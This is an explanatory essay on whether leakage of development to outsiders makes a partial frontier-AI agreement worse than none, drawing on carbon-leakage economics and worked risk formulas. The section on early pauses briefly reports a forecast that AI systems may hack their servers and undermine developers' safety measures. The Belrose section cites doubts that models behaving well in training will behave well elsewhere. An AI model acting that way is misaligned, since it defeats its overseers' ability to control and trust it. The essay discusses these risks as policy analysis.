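# Whether leakage makes a partial frontier AI agreement worse than none

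## What a partial agreement is and how development can leak from it

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, and the work of building them. A few companies do this work, nearly all of them in the United States and China. Some of their leaders and staff now believe that AI capabilities are growing faster than anyone's ability to control the results, and they want a way to slow down. Most proposed restraints would bind only some developers. A partial agreement is a commitment to restrain frontier AI that leaves out at least one developer or state able to build it.

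Work that members of a partial agreement give up may go to someone else. If a company delays training a model, its customers and engineers may move to a rival outside the agreement, and the rival may grow. Climate economists have long studied the same problem, in which a carbon tax in one country pushes steel production into countries without one. With AI, the agreement could also leave the world at greater risk than no agreement would, if the developers who take up the work are less careful than those who gave it up.

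A member is a developer or state that the agreement binds, and an outsider is one that it does not bind. Leakage is the increase in outsiders' development that the members' restraint causes. The leakage rate is that increase divided by the members' reduction, so if members cut 100 units of development and outsiders add 30 as a result, the rate is 30 percent. Leakage is negative if the members' restraint reduces outsiders' development, which could happen if outsiders depend on members' work for their own progress. The risk ratio is the risk from a unit of outsiders' development divided by the risk from a unit of members' development.

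Leakage could be measured in compute, the computing power (mainly specialised chips) that trains and runs AI models, or in the capability that a developer gains. Suppose outsiders keep all their chips as busy as before but improve more slowly, because members release fewer new models for them to learn from. Leakage is then zero in compute but negative in capability.

### Four kinds of partial restraint

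The narrowest kind of partial agreement is a commitment by one company. On 30 November 2026, Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, the US developer of the Claude models, disclosed a delay in training (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). The company put off the main training run for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, but continued smaller-scale internal research, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026). This is unilateral restraint, meaning restraint by one company or country that does not depend on others doing the same.

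When only one company is bound, every other developer is an outsider, and the nearest ones are close behind. The gap is usually measured as a lead, the time a follower needs to reach the leader's current capability. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile write-up of Amodei's essay, relays his estimate that the leading American labs are usually at most a few months apart and that their lead over Chinese models seldom exceeds six to twelve months. Leakage from a single company therefore means first that business and staff go to another American lab, which can begin at once. But that lab works under the same laws and hires from the same pool of staff, so even a high leakage rate might add little risk.

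When the agreement is one country's law, domestic rivals are no longer outsiders. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlines such a law for the United States. Leakage would then mean gains for developers abroad, chiefly Chinese ones, and an American developer could also move its own project beyond the law's reach. Fauchet (2026), in *The AI race needs global rules, not voluntary promises*, regards American guardrails as symbolic at best if China, Europe and others follow different rules or none. However, leakage depends a good deal on what the law regulates. A rule about training applies only to developers under the country's jurisdiction, whereas a rule about sales can also apply to foreign suppliers who want to sell there.

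How long a slowdown can last also matters. Lifland (2026), writing for the forecasting group AI Futures Project in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that getting the risk very low would take many years of slowdown. The US lead over China is much shorter than that, so he concludes that a domestic slowdown would probably also need an international deal. His objection would hold even if nothing leaked.

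An agreement among democracies would close off many of the places an American lab might move to, and would include several of the countries that make advanced chips and the machines for producing them. China would remain the main outsider. Leakage would then move capability from one political bloc to another, so the argument is about power as much as accidents. Amodei wants democratic governments and industry to govern the pace of AI together, and he also writes that authoritarian states must not be allowed to build AI first.

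A US-China agreement that omits everyone else would bind the countries that host the leading developers, and no outsider would be close enough to replace them quickly. Germany's digital minister acknowledged in December that Europe still has to catch up with the leaders in advanced models, according to UA.News' *EU ministers call for global AI safety pact*. Dean Ball, who leads work on strategic futures at OpenAI, has argued that a coordination mechanism would initially need only the United States and China. Development would leak from such a deal as chips, money and staff dispersed to new projects in third countries. Those projects would start far behind, but there could be many of them, and a low leakage rate in the first year would be weak evidence about the rate in the tenth.

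### The channels

The most literal form of leakage is relocation, in which a developer barred from training a large model in one country trains it in another. The closest current parallel comes from US export controls, which keep the most advanced American chips out of China. Chinese companies can get around them by renting the chips in data centres elsewhere. HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* reports that on 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department responded by requiring a licence to export such chips to Brazil and four South-East Asian countries, including Singapore and Malaysia, unless the company involved has its headquarters in the United States. The parallel is imperfect, because export controls restrain a rival while an agreement restrains its own members. But it shows that developers can move AI work across a border without moving their staff, and that governments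 can target the country the work moves to as well as the one it leaves.

Customers can move faster than projects, since a software firm whose supplier withdraws a model can sign up with another supplier the next day. In June 2026 the US government directed Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The company could not check nationality in real time, so it switched both off for everyone for 18 days, according to Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?* (2026). Meanwhile, Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) describes how the US government left Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, outside its non-public framework for frontier releases. Rules that cover only some developers give customers a reason to switch to one that isn't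 covered.

When customers switch developers, this counts as leakage only if the new revenue pays for more development. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* argues that revenue lost by US labs would not necessarily flow to Chinese ones. A customer may stay with an older model or go without. The form of restraint also matters, because a delay in training, unlike a withdrawal, leaves existing products on sale. Anthropic released new versions of Fable and Mythos on 9 November while its next training run was on hold.

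Development can also leak through the movement of researchers and capital. An engineer who wants to train the largest models may leave a lab that has stopped training them, and an investor may sell the lab's shares to buy a competitor's. Before its November stock-market listing, Anthropic warned investors that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors", according to its prospectus, quoted in the Tech Trenches blog post *Same Song, New Ticker*. The early evidence on capital is hard to interpret. Anthropic's shares rose about 7 percent on the morning the delay made headlines, but Tech Trenches points out that index funds had to buy the stock that same day.

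Amodei says that many researchers joined Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that competitors took more interest in the practice once they heard this. He has an obvious interest in saying so, but if he is right, restraint can attract staff as well as repel them. Where it draws them from outsiders, the result is negative leakage.

That leaves rivals who catch up while members wait. A lab six months behind can draw level in half a year by training the model it had already planned while the leader pauses. Followers can also fast-follow, which means advancing cheaply by using what leaders have already shown, published, sold or exposed. One form of this is distillation, which is training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese labs are about six to seven months behind the US frontier and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not fast-follow.

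Catching up counts as leakage only when the pause makes the follower do more than it otherwise would. That could happen if first place looks attainable and investors fund a larger training run. If a lab only carries out its existing plan, it gains on the leader, but this isn't leakage. A follower may even slow down if the pause leaves it with fewer new models to copy.

### Leakage and free riding

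Economists use the term free riding for benefiting from others' efforts without contributing. An outsider free rides on an AI agreement when it gains from the members' caution and goes on developing as it would have anyway. Free riding and leakage have different consequences, though public argument often treats them as the same complaint. If members cut 100 units and outsiders carry on as before, the leakage rate is zero and total development falls by 100. Leakage at a high enough rate can push total development above the level without an agreement. Free riding cannot do that by itself, although it limits what a partial agreement can achieve and members may well resent it.

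Fauchet writes that a company with stricter standards than its rivals falls behind them. That may be true even without leakage. To conclude that the agreement is worse than none, one must also assume that rivals speed up because of the restraint, that a shorter lead is dangerous in itself, or that it matters a great deal who is ahead.

In practice the two are hard to tell apart, because they differ in what outsiders would have done without the agreement, and nobody can observe that. If a Chinese lab doubled its compute in the year after an American slowdown, it might have been reacting to the slowdown, or it might equally have ordered the chips beforehand.

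### Where the debate stands in December 2026

The current round of argument began on 28 July 2026 with an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". Pacing means deliberately slowing capability gains, without halting them, so that safety work can keep up. Fortune (2026) reported that more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed, including Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao. The letter asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing automated AI development, meaning AI research done by AI systems. It does not ask anyone to slow down now. Its reasoning starts from the problem of partial restraint. It says that every company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone.

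OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter, but only a small minority of their employees signed it. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by the blogger thezvi, reproduces a tally based on LinkedIn headcounts in which about 10 percent of Anthropic's employees signed, 3 percent of OpenAI's and 2 percent of Google's. The signatories agreed on little beyond the request. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, Danny Sawyer of Google considers deliberate pacing extremely difficult and possibly more harmful than helpful, but signed because he prefers a plan to a panicked reaction in a crisis. John Schulman of Thinking Machines would prefer the labs to design the mechanisms voluntarily before the government steps in.

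Since then companies have taken some steps of their own. Besides Anthropic's delay, Pachocki has proposed that developers agree on common capability limits and keep to them until they can understand and monitor their systems better. Six companies, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, have also signed a voluntary accord with the White House. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that at a meeting on 3 December they agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the year and to put minimum internal controls in place by 31 January 2027. Those commitments cover how companies supervise their models but don't limit how fast capabilities may grow.

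The two governments are talking about AI, but not about slowing its development. In September they agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI risks and benefits and to open a channel for reporting incidents, according to the official texts quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who had ruled out a pause earlier that month, arguing that China would not join one, said on 10 November that he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release.

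Presidents Trump and Xi then met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for coordination against AI safety risks and for keeping AI under human control, according to the state-run Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Trump, speaking at the regional summit there, opposed global rules that could constrain the technology, EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports. On his return, Bessent described a narrow agreement that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The presidents expect to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

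Before the September talks, China signalled its conditions for going further in a state broadcaster's post analysed by the Center for American Progress. It wanted the two sides to separate genuine security threats from mere technological competition, and it wanted Washington to prove that any rules would bind American companies equally. The second condition is partly a demand for verification, which means checking that the parties to an agreement do what they promised. Even the single-company case lacks verification. Tech Trenches observes that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date for its training run, so no outsider can confirm that the date moved.

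As of early December 2026, no binding international agreement limits the pace or the capabilities of frontier AI. California and the European Union impose binding duties on developers, but neither caps how capable a model may become. Nobody can therefore measure leakage from such an agreement, and every figure for the leakage rate is a forecast or an analogy from another field.

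## When displaced development outweighs restraint: the arithmetic

Even without measurements, one can work out how much leakage would make a partial agreement do more harm than good. The answer depends on what makes AI dangerous. If risk grows with the amount of frontier development, it matters how much work moves and how careful its new developers are. If most of the danger lies in the first system able to cause a catastrophe, it matters who builds that system. The figures in the worked examples are illustrative, not estimates.

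### If risk grows with the amount of development

Take the risk from one unit of members' development as 1. When members cut 100 units, they remove 100 units of risk. Each unit that outsiders add in response carries a risk equal to the risk ratio. Any negative leakage, as a share of the members' cut, comes off the leakage rate. The agreement is therefore worse than none when

(leakage rate − negative leakage) × risk ratio > 1

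The volume condition compares the risk that outsiders add with the risk that members remove. Suppose that outsiders' work is twice as risky as members'. At a leakage rate of 0.3, outsiders add 0.3 × 2 = 0.6 units of risk for every unit that members remove, so the agreement is better than none. At a leakage rate of 0.6, they add 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 units, so the agreement is worse than none. If negative leakage of 0.2 accompanies that higher rate, the figure falls to (0.6 − 0.2) × 2 = 0.8, and the agreement is again better than none.

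If outsiders are exactly as careful as members, the agreement does harm only if net leakage exceeds 100 percent. If net leakage is 10 percent, it does harm only if outsiders' work is more than ten times as risky as members'. The argument from volume that a leaky agreement is worse than none therefore requires a high leakage rate, a high risk ratio or fairly high values of both. If negative leakage is the larger effect, outsiders develop less in total, so the agreement passes this test however careless they are, and a high risk ratio counts in its favor.

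The risk ratio has to compare the work members give up with the work outsiders add. Members might give up their largest training runs while outsiders add mostly routine product development for their new customers. The ratio could then be below 1 even if outsiders are more careless overall.

The volume condition also leaves out what members do with the development they keep. Ritz (2009), in *Carbon leakage under incomplete environmental regulation*, shows how to include it. He studies industries in which only some firms have to pay for their carbon emissions, and he breaks leakage down into how dirty the exempt firms are relative to the regulated ones, how much output moves to them, and how far the regulated firms clean up their remaining production. The first two are multiplied together, like the risk ratio and the leakage rate, and clean-up reduces the result.

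Suppose that members cut development from 100 units to 80, and that outsiders add 12 units, each twice as risky as a member's unit. Outsiders then add 24 units of risk while members remove 20, so the agreement is worse than none. Now suppose that members also use the slower pace to make each of their remaining 80 units 10 percent safer. That removes another 8 units of risk, for a total of 28, so the agreement is better than none. Pacing is meant to make this kind of gain possible, so a calculation that leaves it out is biased against pacing agreements.

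Leakage can be much lower if regulated firms also make their production cleaner. In Ritz's illustrative estimate for sheet steel under the European Union's emissions trading scheme, leakage is about 75 percent if regulated firms can cut emissions only by producing less, but around 25 to 30 percent if they also reduce their emissions per tonne of steel by about a fifth.

However, Ritz assumes that exempt firms' emissions per unit stay the same, and the equivalent assumption for AI may be wrong. If the outsiders in the example were already doing 100 units of development and all of it became 5 percent riskier, they would add at least another 10 units of risk, which would again make the agreement worse than none.

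### If risk depends on who is first

Let q be the chance that a member is the first to build a dangerous system. Let p(member) be the chance of catastrophe if a member is first, and p(outsider) the chance if an outsider is. Then

total risk = q × p(member) + (1 − q) × p(outsider)

Suppose that with no agreement q is 0.9, p(member) is 0.20 and p(outsider) is 0.30. An agreement gives members time to be more careful, which cuts p(member) to 0.12, but it also lowers q by making them less likely to be first. The total depends on how far q falls.

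| Case | q | p(member) | p(outsider) | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No agreement | 0.9 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.210 |
| Agreement, better than none | 0.7 | 0.12 | 0.30 | 0.174 |
| Agreement, break-even | 0.5 | 0.12 | 0.30 | 0.210 |
| Agreement, worse than none | 0.4 | 0.12 | 0.30 | 0.228 |

In general, the agreement is worse than none when losing first place adds more risk than greater care removes. The added risk is the fall in q times the gap between p(outsider) and the new, lower p(member). The risk removed is the fall in p(member) times the original q. At break-even in the example, both are 0.072 (0.4 × 0.18 = 0.9 × 0.08).

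In this example, the agreement does harm only if it lowers members' chance of being first by more than 40 percentage points. That margin is much smaller if the agreement does little to reduce members' risk. If it cuts p(member) only to 0.18, the break-even value of q rises from 0.5 to 0.75. If it merely delays members and leaves their risk at 0.20, any fall in q raises total risk. But if outsiders were no riskier than members to begin with, at 0.20 each, the agreement would not raise total risk even if members were certain to lose first place.

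The formula treats p(outsider) as fixed, but a delay might change it. Safety methods could improve during the delay and reach outsiders too. If that reduced p(outsider) from 0.30 to 0.25, total risk at q = 0.4 would be 0.198, and an agreement that had failed the test would pass it. A closer race might also raise either risk. The formula also assumes that somebody eventually builds the dangerous system, so it omits the benefit of an agreement that prevents anyone from building it.

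### Why the two conditions can disagree

If members slow down and outsiders carry on exactly as planned, leakage is zero, and the members' entire cut counts as a gain under the volume condition. But the outsiders may overtake the members. If q falls from 0.9 to 0.4, total risk under the first-builder formula rises from 0.21 to 0.228, even though no development has moved. Free riding alone can therefore raise total risk if that risk depends on who is ahead.

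An agreement can also fail the volume condition but lower risk under the first-builder formula. Suppose a US-China agreement leads investors to fund dozens of small projects in third countries, with a leakage rate of 0.6 and a risk ratio of 2. The agreement fails the volume condition because 0.6 × 2 = 1.2. But if none of those projects comes near the frontier, members still have a 0.9 chance of building first, and total risk under that formula falls to 0.138.

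The right condition to use depends on the danger. Criminal misuse of AI models probably grows with the number of capable models and the number of developers who guard them badly, so the volume condition is the better guide to it. The first-builder condition better fits the fear that one system will escape its makers' control, or that its owners will use it to seize power. Amodei's insistence that authoritarian states must not build AI first is a concern of this second kind, and a low leakage rate would not answer it. Someone who worries about both kinds of danger has to apply both conditions and, if they give different answers, decide which danger is greater.

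### Economic models of leakage

Climate economists have studied the volume condition for decades, because a tonne of carbon dioxide does the same harm whoever emits it. Their models are useful for AI mainly because they show the conditions under which leakage is high, but they include no equivalent of being first.

The classic treatment is Hoel (1991), in *Global environmental problems*. In his model, each country weighs the cost of its own emission cuts against the benefit it gets from lower emissions worldwide, and each additional cut benefits it less than the one before. If one country cuts more than its own interest requires, further cuts become worth less to the others, so they cut less. Copeland and Taylor (2005), in *Free trade and global warming*, call this kind of response free riding and reserve the word leakage for shifts in production. Free riding still adds to the leakage rate,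 because the other countries emit more than they otherwise would.

This relaxation offsets only part of the original cut. Sturm and Weimann (2004), in *Unilateral Emissions Abatement*, assign numbers to a five-country version of the model for a laboratory experiment. When one country raises its cut from 30 to 40 units, each of the other four lowers its own from 47 to 46. The total cut still rises, from 218 to 224, with a leakage rate of 40 percent.

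Hoel's more pessimistic result arises only if the countries go on to negotiate. As Sturm and Weimann explain, the leading country's early cuts weaken its bargaining position, so the final deal contains smaller total cuts than if that country had waited. The other countries keep the benefit of the early cuts even if the talks fail, so they have less reason to make concessions.

This carries over to AI only in part. Outsiders can relax only if they were holding back out of concern for the total risk, so a lab already going as fast as its chips and money allow would not speed up. A government preparing its own safety rules might drop them, however. The bargaining result applies more directly, since an American slowdown before talks with China on pacing would be such an early cut. But Hoel treats the leading country's extra effort as fixed, and a law that expired if China failed to join would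 leave the United States with something to offer.

Brandt (2003), in *Unilateral actions*, reaches a more hopeful result by changing the assumptions about what countries know. Suppose that one country privately learns that cutting emissions is cheap, and that costs are similar everywhere. It can prove this by cutting its own emissions, and the others may follow. However, the country that goes first is likely to be the one that has most overestimated how the others will respond. A company might likewise show its rivals that a training delay costs little, but only if they could see the delay, and in Anthropic's case they could not.

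Sturm and Weimann's experiment gives little reason to think that example alone persuades others to follow. They had 120 economics students play in groups of five for ten rounds, and in half of the groups one player chose first and the others saw the choice. In the early rounds, most leaders cut emissions by close to the amount that was best for the group, but few followers did the same and most took advantage of the leaders. The followers already knew the costs, so they could not learn about them from the leader's cut, as Brandt suggests followers might.

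In Hoel's model, countries adjust their emissions, but factories do not move between them. Babiker (2005), in *Climate change policy, market structure, and carbon leakage*, modelled relocation and obtained leakage rates as high as 130 percent, high enough that climate policy in industrialised countries would raise world emissions. Most model estimates for the Kyoto Protocol, a 1997 treaty that set emission limits only for industrialised countries, are far lower, at 5 to 40 percent according to Ritz.

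Babiker's high figures come from his assumptions about energy-intensive industry. He assumes that a few large firms compete strategically, that their unit costs fall as they produce more, and that buyers treat one country's steel as identical to another's. When a regulated plant loses customers, its unit costs rise and it loses more, while its foreign rival becomes cheaper. The industry therefore tends to move rather than just shrink. Babiker's estimates are much lower under other assumptions. The IPCC's *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007), a review by the United Nations climate panel, gives his lowest estimate as 25 percent, while Ritz gives it as 50 percent.

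The IPCC considered leakage rates above 100 percent unlikely in practice. Industries that could easily move abroad produced only 15 to 20 percent of industrialised countries' carbon dioxide emissions, and governments tended to exempt or protect them. Transport costs and differences between products also favoured local production.

AI lacks some of those safeguards. An online service has almost no transport costs, and an agreement that exempted the leading developers would restrain little. The industry also has few firms and strong economies of scale, because training a model costs the same however many people use it. But firms in Babiker's model can enter the industry freely, as Ritz notes, while a newcomer to frontier AI needs a very large number of advanced chips. If the world's supply of chips is fixed and fully used, outsiders can add no more compute than members give up, so leakage in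 compute cannot exceed 100 percent. An agreement could then fail the volume condition only if outsiders' work was riskier than members'. This limit weakens over several years, because chip production can grow.

Emissions can also rise when total production falls. In *Incomplete Environmental Regulation, Imperfect Competition, and Emissions Leakage*, Fowlie (2009) modelled an industry with a few competing producers, only some of them regulated, and used the model to simulate California's electricity market. Power stations that have to pay for carbon generate less, which raises the price of electricity, so exempt stations generate more. Ritz, in his account of her work, notes that total emissions rise only if the exempt producers are sufficiently dirtier than the regulated ones.

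In Ritz's model, under common assumptions about demand, exempt firms take up more than half of the output that regulated firms give up. If they took up exactly half, the policy would raise total emissions once exempt firms emitted more than twice as much per unit as regulated firms.

For AI, this means that which developers an agreement leaves out can matter more than how many. An agreement that exempted developers with very weak safety practices could fail at a moderate leakage rate. But two of Fowlie's assumptions are doubtful for AI. In her model, regulated firms cannot make their production cleaner, whereas pacing is meant to let members make their development safer. All the firms in her model also sell the same product, electricity, and Ritz finds that leakage can be much lower if products are strongly differentiated. AI models may be close substitutes for one another in routine office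 work but much poorer ones in the most demanding tasks, where the leaders are ahead.

Finally, leakage can be negative. Baylis, Fullerton and Karney (2014), in *Negative Leakage*, show that a carbon tax on one sector can reduce emissions in another that does not pay it. They set out the model in an earlier working paper, also titled *Negative Leakage* (Fullerton, Karney and Baylis, 2011). In the model, two sectors each use carbon and a clean input, such as capital or labour, which is in fixed supply and can move between them. When the tax on one sector rises, its goods become more expensive and consumers switch to the other sector's, which is ordinary leakage. But firms in the taxed sector also replace carbon with the clean input, drawing it away from the other sector, which shrinks and emits less.

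The balance depends on two elasticities of substitution, which measure how readily people replace one thing with another when relative prices change. Leakage is positive if consumers switch between the two goods more readily than taxed firms switch from carbon to the clean input, and negative if the firms switch more readily. In the working paper's numerical example, carbon makes up half of the taxed sector's costs, each sector has half of the clean input, and the tax rises by 10 percent. Emissions in the untaxed sector fall by about 4 percent if the elasticity is 0.5 for consumers and 2 for firms, and rise by about 4 percent if it is 1.5 for consumers and zero for firms.

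In AI the shared inputs would be researchers and chips. If members moved into safety work and hired heavily for it, they could draw staff away from outsiders, at least while skilled researchers remain scarce. This is plausible between American labs but much less so between the United States and China. This mechanism depends on shared inputs, unlike the one in which followers have fewer new models to copy.

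Fullerton and colleagues mention that negative leakage can also occur when a carbon tax leads to cleaner technology that untaxed firms then adopt. If members of an AI agreement developed better safety methods and outsiders copied them, this would mainly lower the risk ratio, because outsiders might do as much development as before.

The resource effect works only if members put their resources to another use. If they released them instead, leakage could increase. Energy markets have a well-known version of this problem, which Fullerton and colleagues leave out of their model. When regulated countries burn less fuel, its world price falls and other countries burn more. The IPCC cites one modelling study in which this price effect, rather than the relocation of industry, is the main cause of leakage. Members of an AI agreement who stopped buying chips could likewise make them cheaper for outsiders,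 except where export controls prevented the sale. An agreement that let members keep buying chips for safety research would avoid much of that effect, but it would also have to stop them from using those chips for a large training run.

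## The case that a leaky agreement is worse than none

Opponents of partial agreements on AI have mostly argued from scenarios, without estimating a leakage rate or a risk ratio. Their arguments still depend on those quantities, though not all on the same ones, and the opponents favor different policies. Nora Belrose, an AI researcher, opposed a pause in a 2023 debate and thought even a global one would do more harm than good. Carl Shulman, who studies the risks of advanced AI, objects to one country pausing alone. Holden Karnofsky, writing in 2023 while at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, would have supported a worldwide pause but was unsure about anything less. He disclosed he is married to Anthropic's president and has a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI.

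Some of the starkest warnings about leakage come from supporters of an agreement. The Technical Governance Team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) wants states to halt work towards artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI far more capable than people. In *Would ASI development in non-party states undermine a nonproliferation agreement?* (2025), the team describes the dangers of partial coverage in order to respond to them.

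### The careful fall behind while the careless continue

The MIRI Technical Governance Team warns that under partial adoption, "the most cautious and responsible actors slow down while the reckless race ...". Developers who volunteer for restraint, and states willing to legislate it, are presumably more worried about AI than the rest. If they slow down, people who worry less do a larger share of frontier development. OpenAI's researchers make a commercial version of this argument. According to UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展* (2026), they want industry-wide safety rules because more cautious companies would otherwise lose to competitors who disregard the risks.

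Belrose expects that if one or more Western countries paused, illegal labs would spring up there and train models remotely on hardware in other countries. The least safety-conscious researchers would join labs based abroad, perhaps without leaving home. Governments outside the pause would promote AI investment while they had a chance to leap ahead. She expects both the illegal labs and the non-pausing countries to be less careful than the developers they displace.

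Each of these changes would raise the leakage rate, and they do net harm under the volume condition only if the risk ratio is high enough. But Belrose also assumes that AI in non-pausing countries would keep improving at a "somewhat reduced pace". If members' restraint is the reason, leakage is negative and the agreement passes the volume condition, so her argument must rest on the first-builder condition. Because members slow down much more than outsiders, q, the chance that a member is first, falls. That raises total risk only if outsiders are riskier builders than members by enough to outweigh the reduction in risk from members' greater care. She gives little evidence on whether they are.

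When careless researchers leave for another lab, they add risk only if their old employer restrained them more than the new one does, or if the new one makes faster progress with their help. Otherwise, the move changes where the risk arises but not how much there is. The MIRI Technical Governance Team stresses the possibility of faster progress. Few people can advance the frontier, so even a handful could make a large difference to a project that had none.

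An agreement's wording can also exempt less careful developers. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, has argued that strategies for slowing AI are likely to penalise safety-conscious developers disproportionately. For example, a compute limit on companies that aim to build human-level AI would bind those that admit to the aim and employ safety teams, but it might miss a company that claims to be making powerful tools.

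### One reckless outsider is enough

The MIRI Technical Governance Team starts from the claim in Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that superintelligence built with present methods would lead to human extinction. If so, one careless project outside the agreement could "nullify the caution and sacrifice of all party states". The team also thinks a halt by the leading country alone would most likely not be enough, because the country in second place would catch up and continue.

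A restraint can be insufficient without being harmful. Suppose superintelligence would be fatal no matter who built it, and someone is certain to build it. In the first-builder formula, p(member) and p(outsider) are then both 1, so total risk is 1 with or without the agreement. Members give up some economic benefits without reducing the risk, but they don't increase it either. If outsiders take longer to build superintelligence than members would have, the agreement also delays the catastrophe.

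If catastrophe is less certain, the fact that one project can cause it is a reason to stop as many projects as possible. Suppose three member projects each have a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe and one outsider project has a 20 percent chance, all independent. The chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − (0.9³ × 0.8), or about 42 percent. If the members stop, it falls to 20 percent. The agreement would do harm only if it more than doubled the risk from the outsider.

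Anyone arguing that the agreement does harm must also claim that, without it, members would have built a safe system first and used it to protect everyone else. This claim concerns q and p(member). The MIRI Technical Governance Team cannot make it, because the team thinks nobody yet knows how to build such a system safely. Belrose can make it more easily, because she thinks alignment, the work of making AI systems do what people intend, is going well.

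Many replies to Belrose's essay dispute that optimism. One commenter doubts that current methods can distinguish a model that will behave well anywhere from one that has learned to behave well only in conditions like its training. Belrose answers that language models already generalise well to unfamiliar situations. If her critics are right, members' systems are also very dangerous, so p(member) is closer to p(outsider) and losing first place adds less risk. Pessimism about AI therefore makes a partial agreement look less adequate, but also makes it harder to show that such an agreement is worse than none.

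### An early pause uses up slack

Shulman argued in a May 2025 comment that, without a robust agreement, an American slowdown narrows the gap with China and leaves "less slack (and less ability to pause when it counts)". He was responding to Sharpe's *What if we just…didn't build AGI?* (2025), which argues for holding off on human-level AI. By slack, he means the room a leader has to slow down for safety without being overtaken. He argues that the closer the race between countries is as AI becomes very powerful, the less slack anyone has for alignment.

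He explained why the timing matters in a 2024 interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. He expects progress to accelerate sharply once AI can automate AI research. At about the same stage, AI systems may be able to hack the servers they run on and undermine their developers' safety measures. Having two years instead of two months for alignment work at that point could make an enormous difference. Clear evidence of such capabilities would also create much stronger political support for a pause. An early voluntary pause may therefore give up the chance of a later, more valuable one.

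Suppose members have a nine-month lead and spend six months of it on a pause now. That leaves three months for the stage at which Shulman thinks time matters most. In the first-builder formula, the early pause lowers q about as much as a late one would, but reduces p(member) by less. The less p(member) falls, the smaller the drop in q needed to make the agreement worse than none, as in the earlier worked example. A narrower lead might also make both sides less careful, which would raise p(member) and p(outsider).

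Shulman compares the choice to nuclear disarmament. He favours international agreements to cut arsenals, but would oppose NATO immediately destroying all its weapons while Russia and China kept theirs. He does not object to unilateral cuts that signal good faith and still leave a deterrent. By that standard, a short delay could be acceptable. Shulman's concern is the gap between countries, and Anthropic's training delay is small compared with the American lead over China. The delay need not narrow that lead at all while other American labs continue.

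His argument depends on three assumptions, and people have challenged each of them. The most basic is that a pause shrinks the lead. In a reply under Sharpe's essay, a commenter called Larks described three ways in which a pause by one country might not make the race tighter:

- The other country takes a commanding lead and has more slack than anyone had before.
- It feels less need to hurry and also pauses.
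- It slows down because it had been copying the leader's models and smuggling its chips.

Shulman thought the first two were possible but less likely than a tighter race. He saw some truth in the third, but expected the gap to close on balance, with most of the slowing coming early, when it matters less. ChinaTalk has since concluded that a slowdown would reduce the American lead by less than many people think.

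Shulman also assumes that time gained late is worth more than time gained early. Sharpe largely agrees but points out that the closer the world is to human-level AI when a pause begins, the easier it is for one defector to finish building it.

The remaining assumption is that one attempt to pause leaves less political willingness for another. Holly Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US, answered Shulman's case for waiting in the same discussion. She thinks trying to delay a pause or time it perfectly makes consensus harder to reach. If campaigning for a pause builds support for one, an early attempt need not reduce support for a later one. But if the early attempt visibly fails, the public may be less willing to try again.

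Some plans limit how much of the lead a pause can use up. Lifland wants the United States to pause as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then to negotiate. If China seemed determined to race regardless, American developers would resume as slowly as they could without losing to it. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, defends a similar plan for a single company, which would resume training if its pause did not lead others to pause. These plans answer part of Shulman's objection, but someone has to decide when the attempt to get others to pause has failed. Irving observes that companies do not tend to act on ambiguous evidence about what their rivals will do, and a company deciding whether to resume would have little other evidence.

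Pauses can also do damage when they end. Belrose expects members to face growing pressure to lift the pause as outsiders catch up. Meanwhile, chips would keep improving. At the rate she cites, the computing power a given sum buys doubles every 2.5 years, so it would be 16 times greater after ten years. If members lifted the pause all at once, they could train much more powerful models almost immediately and would have little time to correct mistakes.

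In that case the agreement raises p(member). If p(member) rose from 0.20 to 0.25 in the earlier example, total risk would rise from 0.210 to 0.255, even if members still had a 0.9 chance of being first. But the effect depends on how long the pause lasts. At the same rate, chips become only about 3 percent more cost-effective in six weeks.

### Loose rules work as an honour system

Karnofsky fears that badly designed regulation with enough loopholes would create an "honor system", in which people who take the risks seriously might stop developing AI altogether while those less concerned race ahead. Belrose expects something similar inside pausing countries, where lawful labs would exploit the definition of a frontier model. For instance, they might build a model that stays under the parameter limit but uses its parameters more efficiently.

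If nothing makes labs comply with an agreement, development can leak to competitors that it covers on paper. Suppose that five careful labs and five careless ones each do 10 units of development, and that each unit carries 1 unit of risk at a careful lab and 2 at a careless one. Total risk is 50 + 100 = 150 units. An enforced rule that halves every lab's work cuts development by 50 units and risk by 75. Under an honour system, the careful labs stop and the careless ones carry on, so development still falls by 50 units, but risk falls by only 50. If the careless labs then add more than 25 units of development, total risk is higher than it would be with no rule.

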